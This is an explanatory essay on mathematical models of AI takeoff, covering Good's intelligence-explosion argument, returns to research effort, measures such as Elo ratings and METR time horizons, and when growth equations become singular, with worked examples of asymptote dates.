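# Mathematical models of AI takeoff and whether accelerating progress reaches a threshold

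## What a takeoff model is and what it can answer

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems do so much of the research behind their successors that AI progress becomes much faster. A takeoff model is a set of equations describing that process. The modeller picks a quantity to represent the level of AI and specifies how the current level affects the speed of further improvement. The modeller then works out whether progress fades, holds steady or accelerates, and when AI passes a chosen level. Economists, computer scientists and forecasters have built such models, most of which start from an argument made in the 1960s.

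### Good's argument and the feedback loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition implicit: the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is a better designer than the last.

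Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the same step more concretely in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted child, educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. Science would then develop explosively, and in a note Good defined "explosive" as far faster than ever before in any science. This definition concerns speed and does not require any quantity to become infinite.

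In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Both dates passed without one. This doesn't refute Good's argument, which leaves open how much better each successor is and how long each one takes to build. If every improvement is smaller than the one before, the sequence may level off. Good also considered a ceiling on machine intelligence, but thought there probably wasn't one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". It treats the matter as a problem about returns on investment, where the unknown is how much more intelligence a system gains by using its earlier gains to improve itself.

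The loop itself is short:

better AI → more research labour → better AI

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop with two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Suppose a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers. They find a software improvement that halves the computation each one needs, so the same computers can now run 2,000. If the next halving takes twice as much work to find, the 2,000 find it in the same time the 1,000 took to find the last one. If it takes three times as much work, progress slows despite the larger workforce, and if it takes one and a half times as much, progress speeds up.

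That example leaves out several obstacles, which Chan and colleagues group into four frictions: diminishing returns, as when researchers duplicate one another's work; limits on computing power and data; tasks that may be hard to automate; and slow processes, such as training runs that take months no matter how capable the researchers or programs are. Most disagreements between takeoff models are about the size of these frictions.

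For most of the time since Good wrote, this was a thought experiment. It is now a practical question, because AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues, and those companies aim to automate the rest of the research. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025. The loop exists, though people still do part of the work at every stage, and its strength is still uncertain.

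### Four kinds of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity growing at a steady 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, and one growing at 100 percent a year doubles in one. The important feature of a takeoff model is how the growth rate itself changes, and four cases cover most of the discussion. Each column below starts at 1.

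| Month | Linear: adds 1 a month | Exponential: doubles every month | Faster than exponential: grows 10%, then 20%, then 30% ... | Singular: 10 ÷ (10 − month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 34 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 67 | no finite value |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | about 731,000 | no finite value |

In linear growth, the growth rate falls, because adding 1 each month is a 100 percent gain in the first month and a 10 percent gain in the tenth. In exponential growth the rate stays constant, and in faster-than-exponential growth it rises without limit. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the quantity passes every finite level before a finite date, here month 10, where its curve has a vertical asymptote.

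The names describe the long-run shape of a curve and are not a good guide to how fast it is moving today. At month 9 the singular column is at 10, the same as the linear one and about a fiftieth of the exponential one. It reaches 100 a tenth of a month before the singularity and 1,000 a hundredth of a month before, and only then overtakes the exponential column. The faster-than-exponential column also lags at first and passes the exponential one in month 21.

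A rising growth rate does not by itself mean that a quantity will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord warns against this inference with the example of a measure of AI that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. The table's fourth column follows that pattern. Its value after any number of months is the product of finitely many finite factors, so it is always finite.

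Modellers usually produce such curves from a differential equation, a rule that gives the speed of change from the present level. It suits a feedback loop because the current level of AI determines how fast AI improves. A constant speed of 1 a month gives linear growth, while a speed proportional to the level gives exponential growth, as in a population where every animal has the same chance of breeding. The singular column comes from a steeper rule, in which the speed per month is one tenth of the square of the level. Each tenfold rise in level then multiplies the speed by 100, so the next tenfold rise takes a tenth as long. Going from 1 to 10 takes nine months, from 10 to 100 takes 0.9 of a month, and from 100 to 1,000 takes 0.09. Economists use an equation of the same form for research, with an exponent that they have to estimate.

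### Infinite sums with finite and infinite totals

Those waiting times, 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 and so on, never add up to more than 10 months, although there are infinitely many of them. Mathematicians call such a sum convergent: its terms are all positive, and yet its running total stays below some finite number. The standard example is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

The running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on. Each new term adds half of the remaining distance to 2, so the total gets as close to 2 as you like but never passes it.

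Now compare

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

These terms also shrink towards zero, but their sum is divergent, meaning that it eventually passes every number. Grouping the terms shows why. One third plus one quarter is more than two quarters, or a half. The next four terms, from 1/5 to 1/8, are each at least 1/8, so together they also come to more than a half. So do the next eight, the next sixteen, and so on. Because each group adds more than a half, the total grows without limit, but it grows slowly and first exceeds 10 at the 12,367th term.

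Infinitely many shrinking terms therefore have a finite total only if they shrink quickly enough. Ord applies this to the rounds of the AI feedback loop. Suppose the first round takes a year and the second takes six months. If the times continue as 1, 1/2, 1/4, the third round takes three months, and infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If they continue as 1, 1/2, 1/3, the third takes four months, and infinitely many rounds would not fit into any finite time. An observer would have identical data in both cases after two rounds. After three, the difference would be one month, and a failed training run could easily cause a longer delay.

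The same arithmetic applies to gains. If each round adds half as much capability as the previous one, total capability approaches a ceiling, even if the rounds continue forever.

### Three meanings of reaching a threshold

Whether accelerating progress "reaches a threshold" can mean three things. The first is whether AI reaches some important finite level, such as the ability to do AI research without people. The second is whether a parameter of the model is above the value at which modelled progress changes from slowing to accelerating. The third is whether the modelled curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

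People have long confused these, partly because of the word "singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings that writers give the word, from accelerating change to the emergence of superintelligence. One of the nine is "infinite progress", which few people, if any, find plausible. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had nevertheless led readers to assume that a mathematical infinity was involved, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

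A process can cross a level without accelerating or tipping. In Sandberg's simplest model, the linear takeover, human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same amount every year. If human ability is 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 5 a year, they draw level after 18 years and then pull ahead. Progress doesn't accelerate, the growth rate falls from 50 percent a year at the start to 5 percent at the crossing, and the model has no feedback that could cause tipping. The crossing might still surprise people, because they notice differences in ability near the human level much more readily than differences far below it. Steady progress could therefore look like a long standstill followed by a leap.

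A nuclear reactor is the clearest example of a tipping value. Yudkowsky uses it as an illustration, though he disclaims any argument by analogy. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, on 2 December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Over those fourteen doublings the level rose about 16,000-fold but remained finite. The rise was slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. Had k been 1.0006 for the promptly emitted neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a parameter just above its tipping value can produce a gentle rise or a disaster, depending on how long each round takes.

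In models of AI research, the parameter that usually plays this part is r, the returns to research effort, which measures how many times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its tipping value is also 1. Chan and colleagues explain that if research is fully automated and there is no other bottleneck, progress fades when r is below 1, continues at the same rate when r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. They add that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits. An r of 1.3 today would therefore mean acceleration for a while, but it wouldn't determine how much software improves in that time. If the limits stop improvement at thirtyfold, AI passes the tipping value but never reaches a hundredfold improvement. AI can also reach a given level without passing the tipping value. "Fading" means that the growth rate falls, and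 in the usual equation software with r below 1 still improves indefinitely, so it eventually passes any finite level.

Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects growth to become infinite. Some economists have ruled out growth equations with a vertical asymptote, arguing that nobody can have infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg's answer, that a model can be useful without holding forever, seems right. Exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite world either, but biologists still use it to model the early growth of a population. If a takeoff model has its asymptote in 2031, it is sensible to infer that something the modeller left out will limit growth before then. The curve may still fit the years before that happens, across a very large range of capability.

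Danger also does not depend on these mathematical distinctions. Ord points out that if automation gave AI research a one-time, permanent tenfold speedup, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, but the shape of the progress curve would not change.

A takeoff model can answer conditional questions: given these returns and these frictions, does progress accelerate, for how long, and which assumption changes the result most? Sandberg thought this more valuable than the predictions, since a modeller has to put the assumptions where others can see them. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe suggests why that matters. The participants kept talking past each other, and the organisers traced this to different pictures of how automation proceeds:

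- In the "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the research and the gains compound.
- In the "fizzle" picture, AI also does a growing share, but the results are too meagre to drive the next improvement.
- In the picture named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back everything else.
- In the "expanding pie" picture, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

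All of these are compatible with AI writing most of the code. Participants at the workshop did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or plateau, and the organisers doubted that new data would settle the matter, because each camp could explain away unwelcome evidence as temporary. Equations make this harder to do, though still possible, because someone who expects a fizzle has to commit to a value for the returns to research, and someone who expects a bottleneck has to specify how much one scarce kind of work limits the rest.

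## Choosing what the model measures

Before writing an equation for the feedback loop, a modeller has to decide what its main quantity, A, measures, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. AI has improved along a fairly straight line on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by combining results from many tests into one score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of task that an AI system can complete, and this "time horizon" has grown exponentially. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that the two graphs are essentially the same apart from their vertical axes, and that neither measures AI capability itself.

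A takeoff model needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, because growth rates are ratios. The Celsius scale has equal steps, so we can say that a room is warming faster than before, but its zero is arbitrary, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The Kelvin scale also has a true zero, which makes its ratios meaningful. Most measures of AI reliably show only which of two systems is better.

### Chess ratings and winning odds

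Researchers often rate game-playing AI systems with Elo scores, which chess federations use for people. Ord points out that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. The odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If we ignore draws, a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year would have 10 to 1 odds of beating that opponent after four years.

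| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Chess AI's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, doubling about every 14 months, and its share of games won levels off. Ord criticizes papers that contrast chess with other fields because chess AI is improving "only linearly". The same game results also support the claim that it is improving exponentially.

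The odds are the better candidate for a real scale, since they have a true zero and doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against anyone. But even in chess, the odds of winning can fail to reflect ability. Lewis notes that the best engines now never lose to people, mainly because losing takes a clear mistake and engines don't make them, yet few of us would call them infinitely better at chess. Outside games the mismatch is greater. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, their odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, a ratio of 2.25, but nobody would conclude that the first is 2.25 times as good at maths.

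### Intelligence and benchmark scores

Good had general intelligence in mind, but it is the hardest candidate to use. Researchers disagree on what it is. Many would look for roughly human performance across a wide range of tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites, defines it as the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, so a system that needs less data or computation counts as more intelligent. The two definitions could rank the same systems differently. Even if researchers agreed on a ranking, they would still have no units, because a ranking doesn't show how much more intelligent one system is than another.

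A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by the share completed, at least produces numbers. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so slowing progress near the top may only mean that the test has no harder questions. Equal gains in score can also differ enormously in importance. Lewis compares an autopilot, which may be useless until the last fraction of a percent of errors is gone, with a machine that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be transformative even if it usually failed.

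Epoch's index combines benchmarks of different difficulty to try to avoid the ceiling. Its statistical model assigns a capability to each AI system and a difficulty to each benchmark, and an S-shaped curve converts the gap between them into a predicted score. On the standard curve, a system that scores 88 percent is 2 units above the benchmark and one that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below, so they are 3 units apart. These units are logarithms of odds, much like Elo points, so a straight line on the index means the odds of success are growing exponentially.

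The spacing depends on the curve the modeller assumes, and other S-shaped curves can fit the scores as well. Lewis regards this as a minor problem for the broad trend and worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the AI systems available at the time. If progress were stalling while each new benchmark picked up finer differences than the last, the scores could look much as they would under steady progress. With this statistical model, a modeller can distinguish the two cases only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape.

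### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure with a familiar unit. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to jobs that take a professional many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

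probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, so a system with a 50 percent horizon of one hour might have an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. Its odds of success would then be 4 to 1 on a 12-minute task, 1 to 1 on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 on a five-hour task.

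The same curve would give a 99 percent horizon of about 17 seconds, but the data cannot support that figure. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. If even 2 percent of the tasks were faulty, every system's 99 percent horizon could come out as zero.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people. It does not mean that an AI system can work alone for two hours, and AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The people in the comparison are new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and the systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict.

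The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) credits the horizon with putting very different tasks on a common scale, but notes that human time is misleading for some work, such as simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly and AI systems may fail at. METR's tasks are also self-contained and scorable by a program, while much real work is neither. In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

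Two gains of the same multiple in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Treating each minute as an equal unit of capability is worse because, as Lewis observes, it makes the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its next version, 4.6, a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

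*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed their doubling time by less than 10 percent. For a takeoff model, the more serious problem is that the horizon does not measure the speed of research. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix. Converting a horizon into a research speedup would require data on how long people spend instructing AI systems, waiting for them and checking their work.

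### Efficiency and effective compute

Several recent economic models of takeoff avoid these problems by letting A stand for the computational efficiency of AI software. In Ord's account, the amount of AI research labour is the computing power available for research multiplied by A.

This scale has a true zero, and the feedback loop fixes its unit because doubling A doubles the workforce. That is why the usual threshold for r is 1. If a modeller used the square of efficiency instead, each doubling of efficiency would count as two doublings, so r would be twice as large and its threshold would be 2, even though the process was the same. Benchmark scores can't be tied to the workforce this way because nobody knows how many extra researchers a ten-point gain is worth.

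The drawback is that the model describes a growing workforce whose members never become more intelligent. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, and says that an intelligence explosion remains to be modelled. Ord nonetheless considers such a model "something of a lower bound" on what might happen. At every point the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and having this extra option cannot make the best available path slower. The best plan presumably mixes the two kinds of work.

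That argument is sound, but real progress can still fall below the bound if the modeller has overestimated how fast efficiency improves or left out a bottleneck. A modeller can also track efficiency and capability separately, but then has more parameters to estimate.

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so ten times the computing power running software that is three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. It measures what goes into an AI system, and Ord doubts that unlimited effective compute would make systems of the current kind good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Performance may plateau on tasks where no program can judge the answer.

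Epoch AI found some evidence of this unevenness. Progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch cautioned that other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. But a difference in speed does not show that progress on any task has plateaued, so Ord's point remains a conjecture.

### What survives a change of scale

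Taking the logarithm of a measure turns exponential growth into linear growth, as in the chess example. It can also turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth. In the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, each number is the square of the one before, and the growth rate rises without limit. The base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which double at each step. So a claim that AI is improving faster than exponentially means little without a stated measure.

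Singular growth depends less on the choice of measure. The quantity 10 ÷ (10 − month) passes every finite number before month 10, and so does its base-10 logarithm, even though the logarithm is only 1, 2 and 3 when the quantity reaches 10, 100 and 1,000. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular in one measure, it is singular in every similar measure, with the asymptote at the same date. A test for a singularity can therefore use either a measure or its logarithm.

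The date on which AI crosses a finite level also stays the same when the scale changes, provided that the level is defined by something AI can do. For example, the day AI can first carry out all of AI research doesn't depend on the number a modeller assigns to that ability. Forecasts of that day are less robust, because a straight line through past data on one scale is a curve on another, so extending a straight line on each scale gives different dates.

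Measures are dissimilar when only one of them has a ceiling. For example, the odds of winning at chess can rise without limit, even though the share of games won cannot pass 100 percent. A curve that runs to infinity may therefore reflect only the choice of measure.

### Coordinate singularities

Physicists met this problem in the mathematics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removed the infinity at the horizon but not the one at the centre. They call the removable kind a coordinate singularity, and Ord uses the term when discussing measures of AI.

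Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. An AI system that does one task an hour and fails at 10 percent of them has a mean time between failures of 10 hours. If its failure rate drops by one percentage point a month, the mean time between failures rises to 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine, and 1,000 hours after nine months and 27 days, and it becomes infinite at month 10. Over the same period, reliability rises in a straight line from 90 percent to 100 percent. Many real systems never become perfectly reliable, but there is nothing paradoxical about one that does. Its infinite mean time between failures means only that it has stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

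The time horizon behaves similarly. METR said in its January note that there is a good argument that an AI system with fully general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. Ord warns against the reverse inference, that a system with an infinite horizon must have fully general intelligence. Such a system would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computation.

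The definition requires less than Ord suggests. If a system succeeded at 60 percent of tasks of every length, its success rate would never fall to 50 percent, so its 50 percent horizon would be infinite even though it failed at 40 percent of tasks.

Ord also doubts that a horizon going to infinity would shorten the rounds of the feedback loop much, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can do, not how fast it does them. The horizon is therefore a poor choice for A, even though it is among the most widely used measures of general AI capability.

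Abilities that the test doesn't measure may already be lagging. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, a routine part of its own research, its staff found none of them useful.

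## Writing the feedback loop as an equation and solving it

The main equation in most recent takeoff models comes from growth economics, where it describes how human researchers produce ideas. Modellers replace the researchers with AI systems and work out how the speed of progress depends on the level already reached.

### The research equation

Several growth models of the early 1990s implied that technology would grow faster whenever there were more researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of industrialised economies, and modified a model by the economist Paul Romer to match it. If A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers, the modified equation is

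speed of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The factor δ (delta) is the productivity of a single researcher and only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling them adds only 41 percent, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

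growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, a team of fixed size can keep A growing at the same rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves that rate.

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but that sustaining this growth took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as at the start. Jones estimates β for chips at about 0.2. With λ at 1, each doubling of chip density then raises the effort needed for the next by about 15 percent, or roughly 18-fold over 21 doublings. For the US economy as a whole, Jones estimates a β of about 3, so each doubling of productivity multiplies the required effort by eight.

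If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A stands for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power available for research, the amount of research labour is

L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

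speed of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δ × C^λ is just a constant, and the whole loop reduces to

speed of A = constant × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

A affects its own growth in two ways. Better software means more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also means that they have already found the easier ideas, which subtracts β. The growth rate is proportional to A^(p−1), so it rises with A if p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. The threshold follows from the steady-growth rule for human researchers, under which A grows r times as fast as the workforce. Here the workforce is proportional to A, so the two can grow together at a steady rate only if r is 1.

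Chan and colleagues use the letter r for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, here called p. The two are easy to mix up because both have a tipping value of 1 and they are equal whenever β is 1. For other values of β, they can differ widely. With λ at 1 and Jones's β of 0.2 for chips, λ/β is 5 and p is 1.8. With λ still at 1 and a β of 3, λ/β is one third and p is −1.

The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that computing power, C, stays fixed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doesn't expect this to be true. Its report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) holds C fixed to find out whether software alone could sustain the acceleration, without waiting for new chip factories. More hardware would speed up progress further, but a one-off increase in C would change only the constant,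 not p.

The other assumption is that research labour rises in proportion to A. This is natural if A measures how efficiently AI systems run. But most available estimates measure training efficiency, and more efficient training produces better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency too, and call the assumption "potentially questionable".

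### How long the climb takes

Let f(A) be the speed of progress at level A. A small step of size dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by your speed. Adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ gives the time to reach any level X:

time to reach X = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to X

For the takeoff equation this integral has a simple solution. If A starts at 1 and g is its starting growth rate, then

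- for p above 1, the time is (1 − X^(1−p)) ÷ (g × (p − 1))
- for p equal to 1, it is ln X ÷ g, where ln is the natural logarithm
- for p below 1, it is (X^(1−p) − 1) ÷ (g × (1 − p))

As X increases, the first of these approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ (g × (p − 1)), which is the date of the asymptote. The other two grow without limit, though each gives a finite time for every finite level.

The same test, known as Osgood's condition, works for any f that stays above zero. If f reaches zero, progress stops partway up. Otherwise, growth is singular if the integral to infinity converges. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that the modeller doesn't need to know f exactly. If the speed is always at least some constant times A^p, with p above 1, the formula for the asymptote gives the latest possible date.

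Any finite increase in A takes a finite time, so whether the integral converges depends only on how f behaves at extremely high values of A, which nobody has observed. The date on which AI reaches level X depends only on the speed of progress below X. I think the best reason to keep the two questions separate is that evidence about the next few years of research can help us estimate that date but is almost no help in determining whether the integral converges.

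The table below shows what various forms of f imply. It is based on a longer one by Ord, with a column added for the length of successive doublings. The date of the asymptote, where there is one, is t*.

| Speed of A | A over time, roughly | Length of successive doublings | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ A | √t | quadruples each time | no |
| constant | t | doubles | no |
| log A | t × log t | nearly doubles | no |
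| √A | t² | grows by 41% | no |
| A | e^t | stays the same | no |
| A × log A | e^(e^t) | shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 ... | no |
| A × (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | shrinks roughly as 1/n² | yes |
| A^1.39 | 1 ÷ (t* − t)^2.56 | shrinks by 24% each time | yes |
| A² | 1 ÷ (t* − t) | halves | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | shrinks ever more steeply | yes |

If f is a power of A, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular. This isn't true for every f, as the row for A × log A shows. Its doubling times keep getting shorter, but only about as fast as the terms of the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., so they add up to an infinite time.

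Ord suggests how a research process could follow this rule. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. With 1,000 researchers at the start and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, there would be a million after 31 months, a trillion after 62 and 10^24 after 93. The number of digits grows exponentially, so this growth is called doubly exponential, but A always remains finite. Jafari and colleagues propose controls, such as limits on electrical power, that would rule out a singularity by keeping the integral divergent. The integral also diverges for A × log A, so that guarantee would still allow growth this fast.

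Ord reports that in a 2003 discussion with the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred A × log A to Moravec's powers of A. Kurzweil thought doubly exponential growth was already visible in the historical record, and he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the range of equations between exponential and singular growth is narrow, at least in models that treat progress as continuous, because a slight change in how hard ideas are to find could push a process out of that range.

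Which row applies can also depend on how a modeller describes a single discovery. In an earlier toy model on the forum LessWrong, an AI system's intelligence sets the pace of research and is itself some power of all the research done so far. If intelligence rises with the square root of research, it grows only linearly over time. In this model, any diminishing returns rule out even exponential growth, so its author doubted the case for an explosion. One reply was that a clever trick usually improves efficiency by some percentage, not by a fixed amount.

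Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already built a model on this idea, in which each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. When people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially. When computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, the model follows the A² row and has an asymptote. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, β determines whether a researcher's work adds a fixed amount to A (β = 1) or a fixed percentage (β = 0).

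### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, and assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Both p and r are then 1.39, and the initial growth rate is ln 2 ÷ 4.5, or 0.154 a month. This puts the asymptote at 1 ÷ (0.154 × 0.39), or 16.7 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate the same time from these figures in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*.

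In this equation, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. At 8.3 months, halfway to the asymptote, the growth rate has doubled and A is about 6 times its starting value. At 15.0 months, with a tenth of the time left, the growth rate is 10 times its starting value and A is about 366 times its own. The table compares this case with growth at a constant rate and with an r of 0.7. All three cases use a β of 1.01 and the same starting growth rate.

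| Gain in A | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 10-fold | 9.9 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 366-fold | 15.0 months | 38 months | 107 months |
| 10,000-fold | 16.2 months | 60 months | 328 months |
| infinite | 16.7 months | never | never |

Chan and colleagues themselves estimate that progress reaches the tenfold pace at about 17 months. They assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, then add up nine doublings. In the continuous equation, progress already speeds up during the first doubling, which therefore takes only 3.9 months. Li and colleagues find that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the asymptote moves to 19.0 months and progress reaches the tenfold pace at 17.1 months.

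The starting pace matters more than this. Every time in the table is proportional to the initial doubling time, so with the six months that Forethought settled on in 2025, the asymptote would be at 22 months. But the example begins when AI does all the research at no more than today's pace. Forethought expects the first fully automated research workforce to be orders of magnitude larger than the human one. In that case, progress would speed up immediately and all the times would be shorter.

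The value of λ is also odd. At 1.40, doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they duplicate one another's work. In Ord's account of the equation, λ is at most 1. If we lower it to 1 and leave β at 1.01, r drops to 0.99 and the asymptote disappears. But the estimates of λ and β come from the same data, so a lower λ might well go with a lower β. If r stayed at 1.39 with λ at 1, β would be 0.72 and the asymptote would be at 23 months. So r alone determines whether growth is singular, but the date of the asymptote also depends on β, because p − 1 = β(r − 1).

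Li and colleagues also replace the smooth curve with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. The tipping value of r is still 1, but the single date becomes a range. If each discovery improves A by 1 percent, A reaches infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months in nine runs out of ten. If each one doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

### Crossing a level with r below 1

The worked example illustrates the earlier point that software with r below 1 still passes every finite level. With an r of 0.7, A's growth rate falls from the first day and is a sixth of its initial value by the time A has grown 366-fold. A still reaches that level in about nine years, or in 49 years with an r of 0.3. An r below 1 therefore delays AI from crossing a finite threshold, but only something else, such as a ceiling on how efficient software can become, would prevent it.

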